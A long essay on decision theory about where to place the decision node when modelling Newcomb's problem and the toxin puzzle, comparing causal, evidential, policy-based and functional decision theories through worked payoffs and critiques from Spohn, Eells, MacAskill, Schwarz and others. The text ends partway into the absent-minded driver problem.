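Spohn's graphs show the situation as the agent sees it, and the requirement that an act have a single parent reflects this. The requirement may seem too strict, since a woman can sincerely promise to marry a man and decide against it two weeks later, for good reasons. Spohn accepts that an observer could describe this as two real decisions about one act, but the woman herself can't regard the matter as decided while expecting to decide it again.

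He rejects three further restrictions:

- **One decision for each act.** Sometimes it is wise to settle a whole series of acts at once.
- **A decision immediately before the act.** People choose their holidays months in advance.
- **No effects apart from acts.** Decisions also show in people's faces and gestures, and we find it eerie when someone is so controlled that they don't.

His argument depends on the last of these freedoms, because a predictor can respond to a decision only if the decision has effects before the act.

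Spohn also requires that the agent know her decision situation at the first decision node. He doesn't claim to know the right rule for choosing in graphs with many decisions. He expects the rule to work backwards, like sophisticated choice, but also to let an agent settle several acts together, as a resolute chooser does. The toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem each need only one decision and one act, so he can use ordinary expected utility for them.

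### Deleting the decision node

Most models of Newcomb's problem have no separate decision node, and Spohn explains how his graph reduces to such a model. When you delete a variable from a causal graph, you may need new arrows to show how the remaining variables are related. If you delete C from a chain A → C → B, you draw A → B. If C was a common cause of A and B, you normally draw an arrow from the earlier of the two to the later.

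Following this rule in Newcomb's problem gives an arrow from the prediction to the act. But Spohn's ordinary decision graphs have no arrows into an act the agent is choosing, which is how he preserves a version of Levi's thesis about deliberation and prediction. The new arrow must therefore be removed, which leaves nothing connecting the act with the prediction. CDT then recommends two-boxing because the model no longer shows that one decision caused both.

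Spohn therefore changes the rule. When the deleted common cause is a decision, the new arrow runs from the act to the decision's other effects, even if they happened first. The reduced graph is:

act → prediction → money

act → money

He calls the arrow from the act to the prediction a "shadow arrow". When a graph leaves out a variable, an arrow between two events may only mean that the missing variable caused both, so this arrow need not represent backward causation, even though it looks that way.

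His reason for the new rule is that timing should not matter. Suppose a decision also makes you smile. Under the usual rule, the smile would stay connected to the act if it came afterwards but not if it came before, although the decision causes it in the same way in both cases.

This is a good reason to treat early and late effects alike, but removing both arrows would also do that. Removing them would be right for a model meant to evaluate the act by itself. Spohn keeps both because his reduced graph represents the decision. The shadow arrow only preserves the result of the larger graph, so it is not an additional argument for one-boxing.

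The reduced graph can also give the wrong numbers if people sometimes fail to do what they decided. Spohn excludes this by assuming that the agent is sure she will act rationally. Suppose instead that 5% of people take the wrong number of boxes by accident, that half decide on each option, and that the predictor reads decisions with 99% accuracy. Someone who takes one box has a 94.1% chance of finding the million, so the act is worth $941,000 in the reduced graph. But deciding on one box is worth $990,050, because accidentally taking both boxes doesn't change what the predictor read and adds $1,000. The advice is the same in this example, but a modeller who expects slips should keep the decision node.

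### A cause behind the decision

In 1982 Eells also drew a separate decision node but concluded that one should take both boxes. In Spohn's account, Eells reasoned that if the act and the prediction go together and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause. Call it X. The agent's beliefs, desires and intention completely determine her act, so X can affect the act only through them:

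X → decision → act → money

X → prediction → money

When she decides, she is aware of her own beliefs and desires. Once she takes these into account, her act gives her no further evidence about X, and so none about the prediction. Suppose she notices that she is strongly inclined to take one box, and that 80% of people with this inclination have a trait that leads the predictor to fill the box. Her probability for a full box is then 80% whichever act she chooses, so one-boxing has an expected value of $800,000 and two-boxing $801,000.

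In Spohn's graph the predictor detects the decision, and in Eells's it detects something that led to the decision. Spohn's graph fits if the prediction would have been different had the same person, with the same history and character, decided differently. Otherwise Eells's fits. The prediction would have been different if it came from a scanner that reads a finished resolution, but not if the predictor knew only her schooling and blood pressure. The toxin puzzle specifies that the scanner reads the intention, which excludes Eells's graph, but the usual descriptions of Newcomb's problem allow either graph.

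An agent who decides before the prediction may not know which graph is right. Suppose the predictor will either read her decision without error or be unaffected by it. CDT then recommends deciding to take one box if she gives the first possibility a probability above 0.001, the same threshold as for an agent who is unsure about the order of moves. This helps Spohn's case a good deal if the agent does decide early, but not if she first considers the problem after the predictor has finished.

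### Someone who has never considered the problem

In the usual story, people deliberate in front of the boxes, and many first hear of the problem there. Spohn calls this the misleading part of the story. He suggests that such a person may have been committed to one-boxing all along and that her deliberation only reveals this to her. The predictor could have noticed her commitment by observing how consistently rational she is.

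He admits that it sounds strange to be decided about something you have never considered, and that this may be the weak point of his account. He compares it to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you have held for years but probably never thought about. He also thinks people who reflect on what to do often find they had already made up their minds.

There are cases like this. Someone who spends a week considering a job offer may realise that she was never going to leave her city. But she had thought about her city and her work before, and the question about polar bears takes a single obvious step from things everyone knows. Newcomb's problem, however, has divided people who know the same facts and have studied the arguments for decades. Someone who hasn't yet weighed those arguments may have a character that will lead her to one answer, but she hasn't settled on it.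 Her case fits Eells's graph better, with her character as X.

The proposal also seems to conflict with Spohn's own requirement that an agent at her first decision node knows what decision situation she is in. It is hard to see how she could know this years before anyone tells her about the boxes. If she learns what situation she is in only when she is in front of them, the requirement places her first decision there.

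He also cannot assume that being rational commits her to one box. His graph is meant to settle whether rationality favours one-boxing, and it does so only if she decided early. A person whose idea of rationality had always favoured two-boxing would be just as consistent, and the predictor would leave her box empty. She would have done better with a commitment to one-boxing, but if she never considered the matter, she did not choose between the two commitments.

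None of this affects the toxin puzzle, where the scientist explains the offer in the evening and asks for a decision by midnight.

### Changing one's mind

Neal's more general objection is that people can change their minds. Even an agent who had decided on one box before the scan might think again at the boxes and take both. Neal also raises this objection against a related view that treats decisions as long processes.

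Spohn can answer that if she expected to think again, she was not decided in his sense. But that is about how she sees her situation, and the predictor sees it from outside. Suppose she sincerely decides on one box, never expecting to reconsider, and then changes her mind when she sees the $1,000. A predictor who foresees this will leave the opaque box empty. Her own graph showed one decision, but she made two, as did the woman who called off her wedding.

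A modeller can include this possibility. Let s be the probability that a resolution to take one box survives, and assume that the agent takes both boxes whenever she reconsiders. If the predictor forecasts her final act with 99% accuracy, the resolution is worth:

990,000s + 11,000(1 − s) = 11,000 + 979,000s

Resolving to take both boxes is worth $11,000, so even a weak resolution to take only one is an improvement. If she keeps that resolution half the time, it is worth $500,500. But the model now needs a chance node for whether she reconsiders, followed by a second decision node if she does. At the second node, under CDT, she should take both boxes, and the early decision doesn't change that. Neal is therefore right about an agent who reopens the question, while Spohn can be right about one who doesn't.

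### Coherence over time

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to repair Spohn's account by treating the decision as a process that has begun by the time of the predictor's interview and ends when the agent takes the boxes. She may change her mind several times during it, and the predictor can foresee these changes too. They replace Spohn's early decision with the first stage of this process, so the agent need not have made up her mind before hearing of the problem.

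Viger and colleagues argue that her rationality makes the process a single unit. A rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions mostly fit together, and a choice is rational only if it fits with them. Her psychology at the interview therefore influences both the prediction and her final choice. If someone who took one box and won the million had taken both, they say, her psychology would have been different and that box would have been empty. They reject Lewis's small miracle because it would turn a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last moment and so make her choice irrational.

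They compare this to golf. A good shot requires a follow-through, even though the ball has left the club by then. Imagine a golfer with an injured shoulder who wants to stop her swing once she has hit the ball. She reasons that the follow-through can't affect a ball already in the air, so stopping will spare her shoulder without harming the shot. But she hits one bad shot after another, because she can't swing properly while planning to stop.

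The comparison supports placing a decision before the strike, but it doesn't show that the end of the swing matters once the ball has gone. Suppose she swings intending to follow through, and someone shouts a warning just after she hits the ball. If she can stop, she loses nothing, because stopping doesn't change the ball's flight. Her other shots were spoiled because she planned to stop. A two-boxer can accept all of this and still say that an agent who is actually deciding at the boxes should take both.

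If a contestant falls ill after the interview and a friend replaces her, Viger and colleagues agree that the friend should take both boxes, because the friend's choice has nothing to do with the prediction. The usual argument for two-boxing gives the original contestant the same advice, which they think counts against the argument. A causal decision theorist would reply that neither the friend nor the contestant can now affect the contents of the box.

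They also imagine a box with a lid. Lifting the lid to take the $1,000 has a 99% chance of triggering a trapdoor through which the million falls. Leaving the lid closed is worth $1,000,000, and lifting it has an expected value of $11,000. They suspect that few two-boxers would lift it, and they consider Newcomb's problem much closer to this case than two-boxers allow. But lifting the lid, unlike two-boxing, causes the loss of the million, so CDT already recommends leaving it closed. The example persuades only someone who thinks this causal difference is unimportant.

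The larger difficulty is that coherence doesn't favour either choice. In the paper's opening game show, a philosophy student takes both boxes and wins only $1,000. Taking both fits everything she believes about rational choice, and her friends approve. Neal points out that she could also have worked out that the other box was empty, because the predictor had asked her only whether she studied philosophy, and she knew that philosophy students usually take both boxes. In that case, evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends taking both.

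Coherence can explain why people's choices are predictable, but to justify one-boxing, Viger and colleagues also need to claim that an agent should let the dependence between her choice and the prediction guide her after the boxes are ready. They deny defending an evidence-based theory, on the grounds that a common cause explains the dependence. But Eells also accepted a common cause, and he recommended taking both boxes. They think his argument fails because a continuous process has no break at which the agent's awareness of her intention could cut the link to its earlier stages. This objection seems inadequate, because a continuous process can still allow her to notice, near its end, which way she is inclined and that the boxes are already full or empty.

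### Is it rational to refuse to reconsider?

Even an agent who can keep to an early decision may have no good reason to do so. David Gauthier defends drinking the toxin by comparing whole courses of action. In Levy's account of his argument, intending to drink and then drinking brings you a million dollars and a day of pain, which is better than never intending to drink and getting neither. On this argument, you should abandon the better course only if carrying it out would leave you worse off than if you had never adopted it, and drinking the toxin would still leave you better off.

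It would be even better to form the intention and drop it once you have the money. Gauthier replies that this can happen to you, but you can't adopt it as a course of action, because someone who plans to drop an intention doesn't have it.

Levy grants that intending to drink would be rational if you could manage it. But he denies that this makes drinking rational, because a good course of action can include a bad act. Gauthier judges a whole course of action by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. Levy argues that we should judge drinking the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking, and drinking only brings you pain. Even if your intention was a promise to yourself, he adds, the promise was only meant to serve your interests, and you now serve them better by breaking it.

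Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, emphasises more ordinary reasons to keep to a decision: people have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate with each other. If you reopened every plan whenever you could, you would get little done, and nobody could rely on you. So it can be rational to have habits of not reconsidering, and to carry out a plan from habit without asking whether it is still best. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, defends the stronger claim that forming an intention can make it rational to follow through even if you would give it up if you reconsidered.

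Resolutions against temptation are another ordinary case. Bales and Handfield (2021) discuss the Cookie Monster, who has resolved to resist cookies and now wants one. It would be absurd to say that he can't rationally keep his resolution, since he made it to deal with exactly this desire.

The toxin puzzle lacks what makes these cases persuasive. The Cookie Monster will presumably be glad tomorrow that he held out, and a habit of sticking to plans saves time and makes you reliable. By noon, the toxin drinker has her money whether or not she drinks. She has plenty of time to think, and drinking will only make her ill. Levy has the better argument on this point. Gauthier shows why she would benefit from being someone who drinks, but he doesn't give her a reason to drink at noon.

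This affects where the decision node belongs even if she would never ask. Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, concludes from the puzzle that it is irrational to intend what you know will be irrational. If that is right, an agent who agrees with Levy that drinking would be irrational, and is sure that she will be rational and think clearly at noon, cannot rationally make the early decision that Spohn's graph requires. Someone who reliably carries out her plans without reconsidering may be able to make it, whether or not her habit is rational in this case. A modeller needs evidence that she has this habit, and that it persists when keeping to the plan no longer benefits her, to justify giving her an early decision node.

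## Placing the choice at the policy or the algorithm

Suppose an agent does reconsider everything once she is standing in front of the boxes, so the predictor has no earlier decision to detect. If her thinking on Tuesday follows a procedure that someone else can work through, a predictor who knows that procedure and the facts she will consider can still reach her conclusion on Monday.

Some writers therefore model her as choosing the output of her decision procedure, or a whole policy, so that both her act and the forecast depend on that choice. She doesn't need to resolve in advance or have a way to bind herself. The best-known such theory is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend. An agent who follows FDT treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. She asks which output would have the best results, counting its effects wherever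 someone computes or predicts that function.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both show 7336, although neither affects the other. They think it is a mistake to imagine one working calculator giving a different answer while the other still gives 7336. They say CDT makes this mistake when it varies the agent's act but holds the prediction fixed.

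### A node for the decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues make this idea more precise with mechanised causal graphs. In these graphs, each ordinary variable V has an extra parent Ṽ, its mechanism, which sets the probabilities of V given its other causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, D̃. For Newcomb's problem, the graph contains these chains:

decision rule → act → money

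decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → money

This looks like Spohn's graph, but the node on the left is a way of deciding, which the agent can have without having made any decision about boxes. The act and the prediction go together because both depend on the rule. The three theories use the graph differently:

| Theory | Operation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act | E[U \| D = d, observations] |
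| CDT | Intervene on the act | E[U \| do(D = d), observations] |
| FDT | Intervene on the decision rule | E[U \| do(D̃ = d̃)] |

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, EDT still recommends one-boxing and CDT two-boxing. FDT recommends one-boxing because it treats the agent as choosing the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction. It therefore values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, as EDT does.

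### When both boxes are transparent

EDT and FDT recommend different actions when the agent can see into both boxes. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the predictor puts in the million if it predicts that the agent would take only one box after seeing the million.

The last condition is needed to make the problem consistent. If the predictor had to forecast the act itself, an agent could make every forecast wrong by following the rule "take one box if the million is missing, and both if it is there". The graph would contain a cycle, because the prediction would affect the act and the act would determine the prediction. A forecast of how the agent would respond to a full box is a forecast about her rule, and it can be accurate whatever the rule is.

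CDT and EDT both take the million she sees as given, so both recommend two-boxing. FDT compares whole rules without assuming that the box is full. With a 99% accurate predictor, the four rules have these values:

| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
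| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

Under FDT, she should follow the rule in the top row, which means leaving the $1,000 even when she can see the million.

MacDermott and colleagues call this feature "updatelessness". It requires her to choose a rule and to ignore her observations when she evaluates it. If she chose a rule but took the full box as given, the million would be there under every rule, so she would prefer a rule of taking both boxes.

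Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result slightly differently. Their agent has one variable for what her function outputs when she sees a full box and another for what it outputs when she sees an empty one. Her observation tells her which variable to set, but she does not update her other beliefs on it. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which the million was probably never there.

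Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments for leaving the $1,000. CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to one-boxing if they heard about the problem in time, and it should be rational to act as one would have bound oneself to act. FDT agents also never expect free information to harm them, whereas an EDT agent might pay for a blindfold. But Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the argument that FDT agents usually find the million and the others usually don't.

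Like Gauthier's defence of drinking the toxin, the argument from binding moves from the value of being a certain kind of agent to the rationality of the act. Levy's objection applies here too, because by the time the agent sees the million, leaving the $1,000 only makes her poorer.

### A certain loss

The philosopher William MacAskill turns this into a general principle in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should take the act with the highest payoff. FDT violates this principle, and he thinks one of his cases shows how serious the violation is.

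There are two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box because it forecast that you would take the right one. It left a note explaining this. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts, and you know nobody will ever predict you again.

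According to FDT, you should take the left box. An agent whose rule is to take the left box even after reading such a note faces a bomb only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. An agent whose rule is to take the right box almost always pays $100. The first rule is better if burning to death is less bad than losing $10²⁶. But once you have read the note, you know you are in the case where following that rule means burning to death.

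The bomb is a problem for any updateless theory, that is, any theory that chooses a rule without taking observations into account, whether or not the theory uses logical dependence.

Parfit's hitchhiker favours the other side. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city if she believes that you will pay her $1,000 when you get there. She detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The two policies have these expected costs:

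Pay on arrival: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Don't pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Once you are in the city, paying costs you $1,000 and gets you nothing further, just as leaving the $1,000 does when you can see the million in the other box. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. They admit that the moral side of the story may explain the difference, since the driver has saved your life.

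That explanation is a serious problem for their argument. Someone who cares about keeping her word has a reason to pay after she arrives, so CDT can recommend paying too. The comparison supports FDT only for an agent who cares only about money and survival, and people's intuitions about such an agent are much less clear. The bomb case has no such complication, so it seems the better guide to whether an agent should ignore what she can see.

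### Two copies of one program

The other part of FDT, logical dependence, matters even when there is nothing to observe. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that MacDermott and colleagues use, you and your opponent run identical source code and must each cooperate or defect without communicating. You know that the code will produce the same policy in both of you, but you can find out which policy only by deciding.

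Yudkowsky and Soares give this dilemma the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. If both of you cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Your act does not affect your twin's, so CDT recommends defecting, which pays $1,000 more whatever your twin does. EDT treats your act as evidence about your twin's, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and recommends cooperating.

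For FDT, the answer depends on what it means to set your decision rule. A physical change would alter what the code produced in your copy only. Your twin's policy would stay the same, because the shared source code is a common cause of both policies and would itself be unchanged. A logical change supposes that the code produces something different wherever it runs, so your twin's policy changes along with yours. FDT uses the logical change and recommends cooperating.

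MacDermott and colleagues combine the two ingredients in all possible ways, with these results:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Policy-based EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Policy-based CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
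| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

The third theory and the last differ only when the boxes are transparent, and ignoring observations explains that difference. Logical dependence explains why FDT cooperates with an identical program but policy-based CDT does not.

Policy-based CDT intervenes physically on the decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues say that it one-boxes because the physical and logical graphs are the same in Newcomb's problem. This is true only if the agent's rule exists when the predictor examines her and the intervention happens by then. Changing her rule on Tuesday would not change a prediction made on Monday. Policy-based CDT is therefore advice about which rule to have before the prediction. It does not help against Meacham's predictor, who makes the forecast before the agent is born. FDT can still recommend one-boxing in that case because facts about what a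 function outputs do not depend on time.

The theories also need different evidence. For EDT, observing what similar agents do and what they get is enough. For policy-based CDT, an experimenter could assign decision rules to agents at random. FDT depends on the effects of logical changes, and nobody has yet explained, even in principle, what experiment would measure them. MacDermott and colleagues consider this a defect of FDT and suggest that policy-based EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since the two seem to disagree only in problems whose set-up is questionable.

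Ordinary EDT is a poor substitute, as a blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares shows. You may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if you have no termites and will pay, or have termites and will not pay. Once you have the letter, paying is evidence that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying. But your rule has no influence on termites. If their probability is t, the two rules cost:

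Pay: $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t)

Refuse: $1,000,000t

FDT therefore recommends refusing, and so does CDT.

### Act, internal state or algorithm

*Decision theory*, a LessWrong post about Judea Pearl's causal graphs, adds a place to locate the choice, between the act and the algorithm. It asks what an agent calculates when she considers what would happen if she did something she will not do. Pearl's answer is that she calculates the effect of an intervention, which sets a variable in the graph, but his method does not determine which variable she should set.

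The post's middle possibility is her internal state, meaning the physical circuitry between her senses and her movements. A predictor who scans her brain responds to this circuitry, so setting it changes both her act and the prediction. An opponent who cannot scan her is unaffected. With the same payoffs as before, the three placements give:

| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Identical program that cannot scan her |
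|---|---|---|
| Her act | Two-box | Defect |
| Her internal state | One-box | Defect |
| Her algorithm's output | One-box | Cooperate |

The post's author explains in the comments that the agent must treat whichever variable she sets as unrelated to everything except its effects. If she sets her internal state, she must therefore ignore that her opponent came out of the same factory with the same circuits. She can keep that connection by setting her algorithm's output instead, provided her graph has an arrow from the algorithm to the opponent.

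She does not need to be sure that the opponent runs the same algorithm. Suppose it does with probability m, and otherwise chooses independently of her. Cooperating is then better when m is above 0.001, the same threshold as for an agent who is unsure about the order of moves in Newcomb's problem.

Setting the internal state has the same timing problem as policy-based CDT. The predictor scanned her circuits on Monday, but she is thinking on Tuesday. If the model has a separate node for her state on each day, setting Tuesday's state does not change the prediction, so she should take both boxes. The graph supports one-boxing only because it uses a single node for her circuitry on both days.

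### Choosing an output at the boxes

A natural objection is that by Tuesday the agent cannot choose what kind of agent to be. She already has her algorithm, like a programmer who has already handed in her program.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent using FDT asks what would follow if her current procedure came to a different conclusion, which does not require her to choose another algorithm. They accept that agents may be unable to choose their decision procedure, but insist that agents can choose their actions. The procedure has to produce some output, and it does so through her deliberation.

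Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects the idea that this gives her a choice about anything that has already happened. He discusses blackmail, for which Yudkowsky and Soares have a worked example. A blackmailer starts a program that will publish a secret, costing you $1,000,000, unless you pay $1,000. She does this only if she predicts that you will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. A person who refuses has an expected loss of $900, while a person who pays loses $1,000 every time. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to someone who has the letter in her hand and will lose $1,000,000 by refusing. (If the error rate were above 0.001, FDT would recommend paying.)

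According to Schwarz, someone who has already received the letter should ignore how likely she was to receive it, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He concedes that he cannot use neutral premises to prove this to a defender of FDT.

The reply by Yudkowsky and Soares seems right about the output, because her thinking settles how the procedure ends. But the two sides disagree about what else she settles. She can infer that an accurate predictor reached the same conclusion on Monday, and under FDT she may treat this inference as if it gave her control. When the box is opaque, she does not know what the predictor did, so her supposition about the predictor at least fits everything she has seen. When she can see the million, or is holding the letter, FDT requires comparing situations that she knows are not hers, so the objection is much stronger in those cases.

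It may also make no sense to suppose that a function gives a different output. If it gives "one box" for a certain input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if FDT recommended two-boxing when in fact it doesn't, the box would be empty, but it would also be full and contain a round square.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason without trouble about unproved conjectures, some of which must be false. But a mathematician exploring a conjecture does not yet know that it is false. Similarly, an agent can consider both outputs while she does not know which one her procedure will give. Yudkowsky and Soares also want FDT to work for an agent who is almost certain that she will one-box. She has to ask what would be true if a function she understands well had a different value. They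 have no general account of how to answer that question, and their formula works only if someone supplies a graph of what depends on the function.

Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem", which could be true or false without any change in mathematics. This would bring the theory closer to policy-based CDT or EDT, depending on whether the agent intervenes on the supposition or conditions on it.

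He also has an example in which logical dependence causes trouble of its own. A woman is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a happy life is worth 10 to her, a miserable one 1 and never existing 0. If FDT recommended against having children, there would be a 95% chance that her father had none. Her options are then worth:

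Have a child: 1

Don't have a child: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

FDT recommends that she have a child, although she already exists and would be happier without one. Policy-based CDT does not, because her decision rule does not physically influence her father.

A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that the example is inconsistent because her father must have faced the same problem about his own father, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answers that he never assumed each generation was certain to decide alike. The calculation above doesn't assume this either. It works whenever the chance that her father would have had no children is above 90%.

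### What counts as the same algorithm

A modeller who uses FDT also has to decide which other events depend on the agent's function. MacAskill points out that a predictor need not run anything like the agent's algorithm. It might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks most predictors would be like this, so FDT would usually fail to recommend one-boxing, the advice that was supposed to make it attractive.

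MacAskill's example is less damaging than it looks. If a Scottish agent knows that the predictor goes only by nationality, she knows that the million is probably there whatever she does, so EDT recommends two-boxing as well. A commenter on the LessWrong post describes a predictor who looks for a red or blue dot on the agent's forehead, and thinks two-boxing is clearly right in that case. His objection is stronger when the agent does not know which of her features the predictor used. EDT can then recommend one-boxing, while FDT's recommendation depends on whether the feature has the right connection to her algorithm.

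MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a predictor and a mere correlation. Suppose that a physical condition inclines people to one-box and also, by a separate route, causes money to appear in the box. FDT recommends two-boxing, because the money does not depend on the output of the agent's function. Now suppose instead that someone notices the condition, predicts one-boxing and puts the money in the box. A defender of FDT would presumably want to recommend one-boxing. There are many possible cases in between, in which the person filling the box understands more and more of what she is doing. It is hard to believe that the right advice changes at some exact point between the two cases.

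Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence without removing it. A modeller could represent this with a probability, as with m above, and FDT's advice would then change when m passes 0.001. This helps if the agent is uncertain about how the predictor works, but not if she knows every physical detail and there is still no fact about whether the predictor represents her algorithm.

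MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether two machines compute the same thing. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means the same in both places, but the same thing if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours. Nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is correct.

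This example may not matter much to FDT, because someone who knows how the displays correspond can work out either result from the other. FDT faces a wider problem because, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. MacAskill notes that part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under a suitable description. A different output would then seem to imply a different economy, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to her choice.

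A modeller can avoid much of this by choosing clear cases. Two copies of one program on identical machines depend on the same function on any reasonable account. If the predictor is a friend who is good at guessing what you will do, the arrow from your algorithm to the guess is an assumption, and the advice to one-box may depend entirely on it.

### The decision theory as a variable

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Arvid Sjölander models an agent's way of deciding as an ordinary cause, which avoids the trouble with logical suppositions. His graph has a node D for the decision theory the agent follows. D affects her act, and it also affects the prediction if the predictor notices things that depend on how she thinks, such as her eye movements or brain activity. Her age, sex and education can influence both D and the prediction.

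Sjölander does not ask what the agent should do at the boxes. He imagines a policymaker who could give everyone the same decision theory, perhaps through education, and wants to know which one would make people richest on average. Let x be the small sum and z the large one, and suppose that people's beliefs about the problem are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. If the probability of a forecast of two-boxing is p₁ when everyone follows CDT and p₂ when everyone follows EDT, their average winnings are:

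Everyone follows CDT: x + z(1 − p₁)

Everyone follows EDT: z(1 − p₂)

CDT does better if p₁ − p₂ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual payoffs. If the predictor remains 99% accurate after the change of theory, the difference is 0.98 and EDT does far better, averaging $990,000 to CDT's $11,000. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, the difference is zero, and each member of the population gains $1,000 by two-boxing.

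As with Neal's predictors, the policymaker cannot tell from a good record which case she is in. If the predictor has only been checking for philosophy degrees, teaching philosophers to one-box would make its predictions about them wrong without putting any money in their boxes.

Sjölander also considers theories that allow agents to choose at random. If a small increase in the chance of two-boxing makes the predictor only slightly more likely to leave the box empty, randomizing between one-boxing and two-boxing can be best. In an extreme case, a predictor might fill the box for anyone whose chance of two-boxing is below one half. People who take both boxes 49% of the time would then average $1,000,490, compared with $1,000,000 if they always took one.

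The policymaker has a real decision at D because she acts before the predictor does. But her choice does not show that an agent who already has a decision theory should one-box once the boxes are ready. Schwarz makes a similar distinction when he imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. He agrees that the engineer should consider which problems the agent's dispositions will cause it to face, but he does not regard the engineer's choice as a test of which act is rational.

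### Newcomb's Revenge

Policymakers and engineers also need to know what other problems their agents will meet. One might be Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, where the demon puts in the million only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. An engineer should build a one-boxer only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge, and this holds even if the predictors are only 99% accurate.

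Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone can always design a problem in which a given theory does badly. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. The Revenge is unfair by this standard because it rewards behaviour in another problem. Schwarz sees no difference, since both demons pay people for having a certain disposition.

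The two problems differ for someone choosing an act. In the original problem, the demon forecasts the act she is considering, while in the Revenge nothing she could do would change what the demon was looking for. But the difference does not matter to an engineer, who has to choose one disposition for both problems. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. If someone punishes everyone who does what a copy of an FDT agent would do, the payoffs depend only on what people do, yet FDT agents always lose.

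The Revenge raises a more awkward question for the policy view itself. An agent who ignores her observations when she evaluates a rule might also have to ignore the fact that she is facing the original problem. Suppose she once thought that she had a 40% chance of meeting the original and a 60% chance of meeting the Revenge, with perfect predictors. Her two rules for the original problem are worth:

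One-box: 0.4 × $1,000,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $400,600

Two-box: 0.4 × $1,000 + 0.6 × $1,001,000 = $601,000

She should then two-box in the original problem and find only $1,000, because of a demon she never met. If she takes the problem she is in as given, she should one-box. The FDT formula does not determine how much of what she knows is part of the fixed problem description and how much is an observation to ignore. The modeller has to choose, and here that choice determines whether she should one-box or two-box.

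The usual defence is that demons like the one in the Revenge are rare, while people often reward those they expect to be trustworthy. Schwarz agrees that problems like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma have come up often, including in our evolutionary past. But he thinks an engineer could handle them by building a CDT agent that cares about others. If an agent values her twin's money as much as her own, cooperating is worth $2,000,000 and defecting $1,001,000 when the twin cooperates. When the twin defects, cooperating is worth $1,001,000 and defecting $2,000, so CDT recommends cooperating either way. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz thinks almost never arises in a world like ours.

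## Tests that expose a wrong placement

People who place the decision differently in Newcomb's problem often also disagree about what the agent should do, so neither side can use the right answer to show that the other's model is wrong. Mistakes are easier to recognise in some other problems, where a bad placement can make an agent abandon the plan that pays her most or pay to escape her own later choice. A bad placement can also rest on probabilities that contradict each other.

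### One decision carried out at several points

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, return to their problem about a driver going home from a bar. He comes to intersection X and, if he continues, to intersection Y. Exiting at X is worth 0, exiting at Y is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. He cannot tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

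He therefore needs one plan for both. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, a trip is worth on average:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it comes to 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, and always exiting is worth 0.

He reaches an intersection and reconsiders the plan. A driver who follows the plan reaches X on every trip and Y on two trips out of three, so three in five of the intersections he sees are X, and his probability of being at X is 0.6.

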